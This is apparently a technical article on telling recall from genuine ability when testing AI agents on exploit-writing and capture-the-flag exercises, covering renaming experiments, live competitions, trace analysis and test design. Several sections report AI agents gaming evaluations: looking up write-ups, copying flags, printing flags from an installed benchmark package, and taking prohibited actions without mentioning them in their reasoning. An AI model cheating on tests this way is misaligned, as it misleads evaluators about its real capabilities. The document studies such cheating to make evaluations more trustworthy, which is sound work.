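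Some matches could be ordinary mistakes. A model that overlooks a small difference between the new input and the old one will arrive at the old answer without recalling it, and common outputs such as 0 and 1 can match by chance. But such mistakes should have become more frequent after renaming, when the models were generally less accurate. The matches became rarer, which supports the view that the original names had triggered recall.

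This is better evidence of recall than a lower score, and it can be compared with the scores on the original inputs:

| LiveCodeBench result | Original names | Look-alike strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (apparently), old outputs repeated | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, success rate on original inputs | 82.9% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, old outputs repeated | 9 | 5 | 3 |
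| Llama 4 Maverick, success rate on original inputs | 80.2% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Misleading names removed more of the old outputs than look-alike strings did, but lowered the scores far less. For GPT-4o, misleading names removed 11 of the 13 old outputs, and its score hardly changed. If lost recall were the main reason for the lower scores, misleading names should have caused the larger drop.

The drop in scores is also much larger than the drop in repeated outputs. If the check used one new input for each of the 96 programs, Llama 4 Maverick repeated four fewer old outputs with look-alike strings, or about 4% of the programs, while its score fell by almost 24 points. DeepSeek V3 repeated no old outputs on LiveCodeBench, yet its score still fell from 99.3% to 91.8% with look-alike strings. The check probably misses some recall, since a model may recall the old output but not give it because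 it no longer fits, but most of the drop still seems to have another cause.

### What applies to exploit writing

The security experiments described earlier are harder to compare because they used different kinds of names. The SEED Labs experiment used placeholders, while the capture-the-flag experiment used random strings and combinations of common programming words. A model can score very differently on the same program under two renaming schemes, so different results in those experiments need not reflect differences in memorisation or in the difficulty of the exercises.

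Exploit writing also requires skills that renaming affects differently. A model has to judge which part of a program is unsafe, and a false name can mislead it. It then has to follow exact values through the code, and hard-to-copy names can cause mistakes. The models that predicted output could not run the code to catch such mistakes, so their drop in performance under look-alike strings may overstate the drop for an agent that can.

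Tools do not always make up for poor names. The agents on CyberGym could use tools too, but renaming lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score there by 40 points, while it lowered the agents' scores in the capture-the-flag experiment by less than one point. CyberGym's projects are much larger than those challenges, and the agent has to find the flaw without a description of where it is. Names help an agent decide which of many files to open, which matters little when the whole program fits on a page. ExploitGym's projects are also large, but its agents start with a description of the flaw, so renaming might have a smaller effect there.

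The results for the repair models are the hardest to apply, because those models are small, were trained specially for one task and saw only one function at a time. The results show that a model can depend heavily on names, but not how heavily a current agent would. The old-output check is easier to adapt, provided that the correct answer to a security exercise contains a value the tester can change.

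## Evidence from unseen challenges and from records of agents' actions

Testers can also look for recall without changing the code, which avoids the problem of new names making it harder to read. They can use unseen challenges, which appeared after the developer collected the model's training data, so the model has no published solution to remember. They can also read an agent's execution trace to find out where its answer came from.

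### Live competitions

Security competitions regularly provide unseen challenges. In July and August 2025, *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered language-model agents in five competitions while they were still running, before write-ups are normally published.

Giving each agent its own team account would have distorted the public rankings. With one shared account, once one agent solved a challenge, it would have appeared as solved to all the others. The researchers therefore placed a program, CTFusion, between the agents and the competition website. It kept a separate record of each agent's progress, forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, and checked later submissions itself.

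They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two kinds of agent software, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. According to the developers, the models' training data ended between April 2024 and early 2025. For comparison, the same agents attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public set from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They had up to three attempts at each challenge and could spend about $3 on each attempt. The reported percentages imply that there were 176 live challenges and correspond to these numbers of successes:

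| Model | Agent | Solved on NYU CTF Bench | Solved in live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 35 (19.4%) | 17 (9.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 26 (14.4%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 22 (12.2%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 31 (17.2%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 23 (12.8%) | 10 (5.7%) |
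| All | Both | 156 (14.4%) | 66 (6.3%) |

All six combinations did at least twice as well on the public challenges. Their results are not independent, because they attempted the same challenges, but even if they had always solved the same ones, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 100.

The live challenges may simply have been harder than those in NYU CTF Bench. If the two sets were equally difficult, the live success rate would estimate w, the chance of succeeding without recall. The recall formula would then give 8.7%, and recall would account for about three fifths of the successes on NYU CTF Bench.

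### Whether the live challenges were harder

Lee and colleagues compared the difficulty of the competitions using weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks such events. The average weight was 39.64 for the live competitions and 31.64 for those in NYU CTF Bench, which suggests that the live ones were somewhat harder. But the weights are a crude measure because CTFtime bases them on participation, placements and votes. A popular competition may therefore get a high weight without being especially hard, and all challenges in a competition share the same weight.

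The weights behind the live average also vary widely. UIUCTF had a weight of 69.35 and SekaiCTF 55, while the other three had weights of about 25, below the NYU average. SekaiCTF seems to have been particularly hard for the agents. Five of the six combinations did not appear in its ranking, presumably because they solved nothing. Leaving out SekaiCTF would raise the live success rate to at most about 8%, so it explains only a small part of the gap.

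The results for the individual models fit the explanation that the live challenges were harder. The success rate on the public set was 2.3 times the live rate for GPT-4.1, 2.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 times for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Harder challenges could well affect all three models about equally, whereas contamination would probably vary more because different companies trained them. But each model had only 18 to 26 live successes, too few to rule out real differences in contamination.

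Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination, and they describe their findings as indicative. They also note that the three models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is mildly reassuring for people who use public challenges only to compare models, although the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

### An instruction not to use prior knowledge

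Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce recall on NYU CTF Bench by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely only on the model's own reasoning. They tested this on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

The two models solved 49 of 360 challenges without the instruction and 35 with it. GPT-4.1's total fell from 26 to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 23 to 18. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

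The figures don't establish this. In a simple test that treats the two sets of results as unrelated, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. A paired test, which compares the two results for each challenge, would be more sensitive and might well meet that cutoff, but it requires the number of challenges that changed in each direction, which the paper does not give.

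Even a definite drop would be hard to interpret. Taken literally, the instruction forbids a model from using anything it learned in training, including what a buffer overflow is. The researchers meant to allow general security knowledge but did not say so in the instruction. A model trying to follow it might have avoided a standard technique or given up early. It might also have failed to follow it, because a model may not be able to distinguish ideas that came from a write-up from general knowledge.

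The instruction was also meant to discourage searches for known solutions. D-CIPHER had no search tool, but it could run commands, and a later version of the agent used them to download web pages. If the original version could do this too, part of the drop may be due to the agent looking up fewer solutions.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a similar problem with an overly broad rule. CAISI had told models not to look up "any additional information" about the flaws in CVE-Bench, although it considered downloading the affected program's source code reasonable. The new rule allows models to download the source code but not exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. A model can follow a rule about specific actions more easily than a rule about what it may know, and a tester can check the trace for violations.

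### How much lookup raises scores

Lee and colleagues then gave D-CIPHER a web search tool. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 of 540 combinations of model and challenge. In the logs, the researchers found 71 attempts to use published answers. In 63 of these the agent copied a flag, and in eight it used a write-up.

The 63 copied flags nearly match the 62 additional successes, so copying may explain almost the whole increase. The match could be partly coincidence, since the agent might have solved some of the challenges where it copied the flag anyway, and general information from the web may have helped it solve others. In one challenge, the agent searched for common challenge types and techniques, read a general tutorial, and worked out the attack from the program. The version without web search also solved this challenge.

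In another case, the agent found the documentation for NYU CTF Bench and installed the benchmark's software package, which contained the flags for all the challenges. It then printed the flag from the package.

The prompt required every plan to start with a web search, and its example plan suggested researching "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend this by saying that human competitors also begin by searching for relevant techniques. But competitors normally cannot find a write-up of their challenge during a live competition.

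In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would look up solutions without being told to. They gave 22 models web tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Each model attempted every challenge three times, once without a rule against shortcuts, once with a short rule, and once with a detailed rule that threatened automatic failure. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the agent searched for a published solution or looked for the flag in its own test environment, even if this did not help. A model and a pattern-matching program checked every trace, and a human reviewer resolved the remaining disagreements.

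| Rule | Attempts with cheating | Successes | Successes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 of 506 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) |
| Short | 18.6% | 204 of 483 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) |
| Detailed | 8.5% | 185 of 506 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) |

The total for the short rule is lower because the researchers excluded one model's invalid run.

Without a rule, the two success rates differ by 15 points, and Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating. This probably overstates how much cheating raised the score, because the agents could have solved some of those challenges on their own. Under the two rules, they solved 34% to 36% of the challenges without cheating, which suggests that cheating added perhaps five to seven points to the original 41.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, succeeded on 19 challenges without a rule but cheated on 11 of them. Under the short rule,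 it solved 20, none by cheating.

Models relied almost entirely on shortcuts to solve some challenges. Without a rule, they obtained the flag 20 times on three of the cryptography challenges, and cheated every time. Across both rules, they succeeded only once without cheating on these challenges. Each model had one attempt per challenge and rule, so small differences between models may be noise.

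The extra successes without cheating also contrast with the drop after models were told not to use prior knowledge. The rules in the Cybench experiment prohibited certain actions but let the models use what they knew, so the successes that Kouremetis and colleagues count as clean may include remembered solutions.

CAISI had found much less lookup in its own records. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded through lookup in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the other models it checked. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, 15% of the attempts without a rule succeeded and involved cheating.

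CAISI's figure may be lower because Kouremetis and colleagues used newer models, gave them dedicated search tools, and counted a success as cheating even if the search had not produced the answer. These reasons seem more likely than the one Kouremetis and colleagues suggest, which is that other testers may already have had rules that discouraged cheating. CAISI says its Cybench instructions did not prohibit looking up flags or walkthroughs.

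### Why renaming code does not stop lookup

Agents usually find write-ups by searching for the name of the challenge or competition, so renaming the variables in the program does not stop them. In one attempt that Kouremetis and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 began analysing a compiled program, recognised it as a challenge from GlacierCTF 2023, and searched for the competition by name. It downloaded the organisers' collection of write-ups and found the flag in a solution script. In another attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a web challenge for more than 200 messages before searching for its name. It found a write-up that described how to bypass a filter that had blocked it, adapted the method, and solved the challenge.

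In the second attempt, the agent did real work before and after the search. A tester who checked only whether the agent had attacked the target would find a working attack, even though the decisive idea came from someone else.

To prevent such searches by renaming, a tester would have to change the challenge's name, file names and description as well as the code. The flag format is another clue, because many competitions start every flag with their own abbreviation. In the case that CAISI reported, GPT-5 searched a downloaded write-up for "HTB", the start of flags from HackTheBox. Even without these clues, an agent could search for an unusual combination of technical features.

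Restricting internet access is more dependable, but a complete ban would also block legitimate uses. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or use a public database of factored numbers. It now runs coding tests offline but allows agents in security tests to install packages and visit approved websites. Allowing package installation still requires care, because the agent that printed a flag from NYU CTF Bench's own package had installed that package with an ordinary command.

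### Tracing where a flag came from

A tool called CTF-ABACUS examines every successful attempt to determine how the agent obtained the flag. In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reported results for 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from InterCode, Cybench, HackTheBox and a smaller set called CTFTiny. Three models were American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2). All six ran in D-CIPHER.

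The tool first puts the agent's actions and their results in order. It then finds where the correct flag first appears, which may be in output from the target, in material from an outside source, or only in the model's reasoning. Finally, a language model looks for the first action that attacks the target. When the flag comes from the target, the tool labels the attempt a genuine solve if such an action came first and otherwise treats the flag as exposed. People reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning.

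The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The published shares and counts give the following breakdown:

| How the agent obtained the flag | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By carrying out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| By deriving it in reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| From an exposed flag | 151 | 14.3% |
| By recalling it | 9 | 0.9% |
| By looking it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Through a leak, a guess or an unclear route | 3 | 0.3% |

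The researchers count a flag derived in reasoning as supported if a person has verified the derivation. They classify the last four rows, 16.2% of the flags, as unsupported. Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as recall and lookup combined, so faults in the test environment were a much larger visible problem than memory.

The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. In robust-cbc, one of Cybench's cryptography challenges, the environment exposed the flag, so all six models obtained it without the intended attack. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, no model solved the same challenge without cheating, whether or not there was a rule. A public challenge can thus be trivial in one test environment and very hard in another.

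Some exposed flags may reflect legitimate work. Searching a file for readable text can be sensible analysis, and it may be the intended solution to an easy challenge. The researchers acknowledge that an exploit can look like a shortcut when a challenge is trivial. They also found that a simple keyword check on the command that revealed the flag did not distinguish attempts with a demonstrated attack from unsupported ones. The check marked 28.2% of the supported attempts and 29.0% of the unsupported ones.

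### Remembered flags and remembered methods

In one of the clearest cases of recall, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted an InterCode challenge that required it to download a program and run it to get the flag. The agent could not reach the website and never obtained the program, but it called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag. Nothing in its environment contained the flag, so memory is by far the most plausible source.

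Renaming could easily have missed this, because the agent needed no program code to recall the flag. The same problem could have affected the renaming experiment by Honarvar and colleagues, which also used mostly InterCode challenges.

The case was easy to recognise because the download had failed. If it had succeeded, the agent might have run the program and received the flag, leaving a trace that looked like an ordinary solution even though the model already knew the answer. Nine is therefore the minimum number of recalled flags. A similar failure exposed a case of lookup, when Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target of a Cybench challenge and copied the flag from the organisers' public write-up.

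Earlier evidence also suggests that models rarely recall flags. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess Cybench flags from words in the task but never succeeded. If the models had memorised many of those flags, some guesses would probably have been right.

A remembered method is much harder to detect. Suppose one agent finds the flaw in an unfamiliar program and works out an attack, while another recognises the program and follows steps it remembers from a write-up. Both get the flag by attacking the target, so CTF-ABACUS labels both attempts genuine solves. An attempt also gets this label if the agent remembers the complete solution code and runs it.

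The 72.9% of flags backed by an attack may therefore include many that depended on recall. The trace shows that the agent could carry out the attack, but usually not how it thought of it. The low number of recalled flags is also consistent with the large gap between public and live challenges in the CTFusion experiment, because much of that gap could come from remembered methods, which would leave few recalled flags in a trace.

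A very direct solution does not by itself show memorisation, because an expert also wastes few steps. CTF-ABACUS measures how steadily an agent advances from gathering information to attacking the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, the genuine solves scored 0.80 and the unsupported recoveries 0.50. An agent following a remembered method would presumably also advance steadily, so it would look more like a genuine solver than an agent that tried several ideas would.

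A model's written reasoning can help reveal recall when it mentions a known challenge, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the model did not use recall. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often did not discuss a prohibited action in their reasoning before taking it. When asked afterwards, they described the action as wrong less than half the time. AISI could still identify these cases from the models' actions, but a tester usually cannot identify recall that way.

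### How the researchers checked the labels

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each labelled every attempt independently. This reduced the risk that a judge would favour a model from its own family. An automated audit then compared the labels with the traces and gave them an average score of 98.3 out of 100. However, each auditor came from the same family as the judge it checked, so the two may have shared some errors.

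Security researchers also reviewed 92 attempts without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases where the flag appeared without a demonstrated attack. These percentages are consistent with 72 of 77 attempts and 13 of 15, so the second figure is quite uncertain because the sample is small. If the same error rates applied to all flags from the target, the share backed by an attack would fall from 73% to about 70%.

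The count of nine recalled flags depends on human judgement, and the paper does not report how often reviewers agreed on those cases. The judges also had no label for remembered methods, so the checks did not cover them.

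## Designing a test that separates recall from ability

An execution trace can show that an agent attacked the target, but usually not whether it remembered the attack. To find out, a tester has to design the test so that recall and ability lead to different results. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of agents that meet deceptive material inside a challenge, notes that capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) suit such comparisons because a tester can change one item while keeping the flaw, the solution and the flag fixed. Renaming identifiers is one such change, but it can affect both the agent's recall and its reading of the code, so a tester has to combine it with other changes.

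### Unseen exercises as a control

The test should also include exercises the model has not seen, renamed in the same way as the known ones. If the model's score falls on the unseen exercises, either the new names made the code harder to understand or the drop is due to chance.

Suppose renaming lowers a model's score from 60% to 40% on known exercises and from 45% to 35% on unseen ones. If the new names reduce the model's ability equally on both sets, they account for 10 of the 20 points lost on the known exercises. The other 10 points are the excess drop, which may be due to lost recall.

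The control also lowers the estimate of recall. From the known exercises alone, the recall formula gives recall in one third of attempts. With the control, the tester can assume that the model would have solved 50% of the original known exercises without recall, because losing 10 points to the new names would then leave it at 40%. Recall in 20% of attempts is enough to raise the score from 50% to 60%.

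The two sets do not need the same starting score, since the tester compares drops instead of scores. This is an advantage over comparing public challenges with live competitions, where harder live challenges could explain the whole gap. Difficulty still matters a little, because new names might lower both scores by the same proportion, not the same number of points. In the example, the excess would then be 8.6 points instead of 10. The choice between these two assumptions matters far more when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model could solve 99% of the known exercises without recall, recall could add at most one point to its score, so there would be almost no excess drop to measure.

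Names also have to be equally useful in both sets, which is harder to arrange. In an early trial of output prediction, Le and colleagues found success rates of 85.7% on ClassEval and 85.4% on LiveCodeBench with the original names, and 76.1% and 71.2% after renaming. With ClassEval as the control, LiveCodeBench would show an excess drop of 4.6 points, although both sets are public and had nearly equal success rates before renaming. Recall, the type of program or chance may each have contributed to this difference. A tester should at least match the two sets in length, type of flaw, number of identifiers and how descriptive the names are.

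Unseen exercises can also be too similar to known ones. If a tester writes a new buffer-overflow exercise by lightly editing the SEED program, a model may apply a remembered SEED solution to it. Recall then raises the score on both sets, so the excess drop may not reflect it.

An excess of zero does not rule out recall either, because a model may still recognise known exercises by their structure. Suppose that, without recall, a model would solve 45% of the exercises in either set before renaming and 35% afterwards. Suppose also that it recalls solutions to the known exercises in 52% of attempts before renaming and 44% afterwards. Its score on the known exercises then falls from 73.6% to 63.6%. This is the same 10-point drop as on the unseen exercises, so the excess is zero even though the model recalls solutions to the known exercises in about half its attempts. If renaming had not reduced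 recall at all, the excess would be negative, because renaming would lower the score only on attempts where the model did not recall the solution.

### Making remembered solutions fail

A tester can avoid this problem by changing the exercise so that it needs a different solution, as well as changing the names. A remembered solution then fails no matter how the model recognised the exercise, and the tester can identify that solution if the model submits it.

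In the SEED buffer-overflow lab, the tester can vary the buffer size, which instructors already change from year to year. The lab has four levels of attack, each with its own buffer size. Du (2020), in *Buffer Overflow Attack Lab (Set-UID Version)*, recommends 100 to 400 bytes for levels 1 and 3 and 100 to 200 bytes for level 2, and fixes level 4 at 10 bytes.

A change of one or two bytes may not be enough, because compilers often round sizes up. Some solutions also work for a range of sizes. The tester should therefore run the published solutions on the changed program and confirm that they fail.

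A value that differs for every student gives a clearer sign of recall. In a buffer-overflow exercise from Carnegie Mellon University, all students attack the same program, but the solution typically depends on a "cookie", a number computed from the student's user ID. A student who copies another student's solution therefore uses the wrong cookie. A tester could give the model a new user ID and search its answers for cookies from published solutions. A match is unlikely to be chance, because the cookie in the university's example has eight hexadecimal digits and so more than four billion possible values.

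Buffer sizes are less distinctive. A model that doesn't remember the lab might still assume 100 bytes because it is a common round number. The tester can check for this by counting how often the model assumes 100 bytes in unseen exercises where that size is also wrong. Published copies of the lab use different buffer sizes, so the tester also needs a list of old answers.

Changing the solution while keeping the original names is especially informative because the code stays as easy to read as before. A model that recalls the solution in 20% of attempts and solves 50% of the rest scores 60% on the original version. On the changed version, the recalled solution no longer works. If the model always discards it and solves those attempts at its usual 50% rate, it will score 50%. If it always submits the recalled solution, it will score 40%, and old answers will appear in 20% of attempts. A model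 that solves 60% without any recall will still score 60%, as long as the change does not affect difficulty.

The same change reveals the recall that renaming missed in the example with no excess drop. The score on the known exercises in that example would fall from 73.6% to between 21.6% and 45%.

An agent that can run code may try the old solution, adjust the size when it fails, and then succeed. Its final answer then shows no sign of recall, so the tester must also look for old answers in its earlier attempts, much as Le and colleagues looked for old outputs among predictions for new inputs.

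A model can still pass after a value is changed if it remembers the method, or remembers code that calculates the value. To make recall fail, the tester would have to change the flaw or the way to reach it, which amounts to writing a new exercise. Some generated tests change less. *DyCodeEval*, for example, rewrites the context of programming problems but keeps their core logic, so a remembered solution may still work if the model recognises the problem despite the new wording.

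### Withholding the information needed

Recall also shows when a model solves a task that lacks the information needed to solve it. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) reports that models solved programming and mathematics problems even after noise and deletions had removed key instructions and made the text unintelligible to humans. The researchers did not see this with problems published after the models' knowledge cut-off, and they interpret the pattern as strong memorisation or overfitting.

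*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a similar check on BOTS v1, a public exercise in investigating attacks from security records. Models without tools still gave a substantial number of correct answers, though the number varied by model. The researchers conclude that testers need to check for contamination before interpreting absolute scores.

A tester could give the model the title and instructions of an exploit-writing exercise but leave out the program. A general description of the attack would show only that the model knows the type of flaw, but if the model produced the exact cookie from a published solution, it would almost certainly be recalling it.

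### Keeping the difficulty comparable

Changing a value can make an exercise harder. Du keeps the level-4 buffer small to make that level more challenging than the others. A tester who reduced a 100-byte buffer to 10 bytes would probably see a lower score even if the model had not memorised the exercise. In a cryptography challenge, a new key might be easier or harder to break than the old one.

Trying several new values helps distinguish difficulty from recall. Suppose a model scores 60% with the published buffer size of 100 bytes and between 45% and 50% with 140, 200, 260, 300 and 380 bytes. Only the published size stands out, which suggests recall. If the score fell steadily as the buffer grew, difficulty would be the more likely cause. Including round numbers such as 200 and 300 helps check whether the model scores higher with 100 simply because round numbers make the arithmetic easier.

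The tester can also make the same kind of change to unseen exercises. No published solution contains either the old or the new value, so a lower score after the change would suggest that the change itself made the exercises harder.

### Preparing and running the versions

The tester should use more than one naming scheme and report each separately. Honarvar and colleagues published a single combined score for names made from programming words and names made from random strings. If only one scheme had lowered performance, the combined score would have hidden much of the difference. If scores dropped similarly with, say, placeholder names and natural synonyms, a quirk of one scheme would be a less likely cause.

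It is best to remove revealing titles, file names and printed messages in a separate version, because a program that prints a different message no longer behaves identically. If the score falls only on this version, and only for known exercises, the model probably used these clues to recognise the exercises.

Each attempt should have a fresh flag, as Wang and colleagues arranged in ExploitGym. Replacing the flag can take some work in older challenges. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) explains that every InterCode challenge has a file with its description and correct flag. Editing that file changes which flag the grader accepts, but the old flag may still be encrypted or hidden in the challenge's other files, which the tester then has to rebuild. If an agent submits the old flag after these changes, it must have remembered it or looked it up.

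The tester also has to confirm that every version can be solved, since even the originals may be faulty. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* excluded ten InterCode tasks because of errors. Honarvar and colleagues started with 19 InterCode challenges that models could reliably solve and dropped five, some because deliberate syntax errors prevented automatic editing and others because the reference solution was faulty or missing.

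In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an experienced penetration tester (a specialist who attacks systems with their owners' permission) solved every challenge by hand before the models attempted them. A person can notice misleading instructions, while a script that runs the reference solution can check hundreds of versions.

The tester should count refusals separately because they can hide a drop in success after renaming. Suppose a model refuses 20% of attempts on the original version and 5% on the renamed one, and its success rate across all attempts falls from 60% to 57%. Among the attempts it did not refuse, its success rate fell from 75% to 60%. The tester should report both comparisons, since the model may refuse some exercises more often than others.

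Other failures are also weak evidence about recall or ability. For *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government AI safety institutes jointly tested agents on Cybench and InterCode. Besides success, the institutes recorded whether an agent complied with the task, gave up, called its tools incorrectly or ran into missing files. If missing files affect only the renamed version, the tester should repair that version and repeat the attempts.

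The agent needs the same tools and limits for every version of the exercise. Random names use more tokens, so the tester should check whether attempts on the renamed version reach the token limit more often, and repeat some of those attempts with a higher limit.

Trace inspection should also cover every version. An agent that finds an exposed flag can submit it whatever the identifiers are called, so these successes make the drop in score after renaming look smaller. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, counting only flags backed by an attack lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the models' ranking.

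### How many exercises a test needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on two versions and p̄ is their average, the number of independent attempts needed for each version is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the tester would report a difference in 5% of experiments if none existed. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For success rates of 60% and 40%, the formula gives 97 attempts per version.

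Detecting an excess drop takes many more attempts, because it is smaller and combines the noise from four scores. Detecting the 10-point excess in the earlier example with the same power takes about 750 independent attempts on each version of each set, or 3,000 in total.

Repeated runs on one exercise are not independent. If a tester runs each of k exercises m times, the km attempts are worth about this many independent ones:

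km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs on the same exercise, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always have the same result. With five exercises, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to only 9.5 independent ones. More runs of the same exercises would never raise this figure above 10. Only more exercises can do that, and they have to differ in substance, because five programs with the same password check add little more information than one.

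Comparing each exercise with its own renamed version removes some of the noise, because differences in difficulty between exercises largely cancel out. The tester calculates a drop for each exercise, and the precision depends on how much these drops vary. If they have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting an average drop of 20 points takes about 20 exercises. Detecting that known exercises drop 10 points more than unseen ones takes about 140 of each. Extra runs reduce the variation due to chance but not the real differences between exercises.

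Whatever the size of the test, Le and colleagues recommend reporting the change after renaming together with its uncertainty.

Even a few old answers can be convincing, since one cookie from a published solution is strong evidence of recall. Finding none in 100 independent attempts is less conclusive, because the true rate of old answers could still be as high as about 3%, and the model may have remembered solutions without submitting them.

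### Unpublished flaws as test material

Testers can also avoid memorised solutions by using newly found, unpublished flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in 2026. They can let the model search real software for such flaws, or give it one and ask for an exploit.

If the model searches for the flaws itself, the tester cannot calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws exist. Supplying the flaws solves this problem, but the tester first has to find enough of them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects in *CyberGym*, far more than the 140 known exercises in the calculation above, but few testers could assemble even 140 unpublished ones.

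Results on unpublished flaws are also hard to compare. Other researchers cannot repeat the test while the flaws are secret, and after publication the solutions may enter the training data of later models. A tester who replaces the flaws for each new model cannot easily tell whether the new model is better or the new flaws are easier.

If a flaw is in software that people use, researchers also have to report it to the developers. Until the developers fix it, a leak could help attackers, and sending the details to a model hosted by another company adds another chance of a leak. Publishing the details after the fix makes users safer, but the flaw can then no longer serve as unseen test material.

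For most tests of recall, new programs with planted flaws are probably more practical than unpublished flaws in real software. Nobody depends on the new programs, so their flaws need no disclosure, and the tester can match them to known exercises and keep them private for testing later models. The programs take work to write, and their flaws may be less realistic than those in established software. The tester could then use a few unpublished flaws to check whether the results extend to real programs.

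### Interpreting the results

The conclusions in the table depend on comparable sets and enough exercises to measure the drops. The solution change in the third column keeps the original names.

| Known exercises after renaming | Unseen exercises after renaming | Known exercises after a solution change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Equally large drop | No drop, no old answers | The new names made the code harder to understand, and there is no sign of remembered solutions |
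| Large drop | Smaller drop | Drop, with old answers | The model recalled solutions, and the original names probably helped it to do so |
| Large drop | Smaller drop | No drop, no old answers | Names were more useful in the known exercises, or they reminded the model of a method that still works |
| No drop | No drop | Drop, with old answers | The model recalled solutions and recognised the exercises without their names |
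| No drop | No drop | No drop, no old answers | There is no sign of remembered solutions, but the model may have remembered a method |
| Any result | Any result | Drop without old answers, and a similar drop on unseen exercises | The solution change probably made the exercises harder, so the tester should try a different one |
| Score stays near 100% | Score stays near 100% | Score stays near 100% | The model does not need a stored solution for these exercises, but it may have one |
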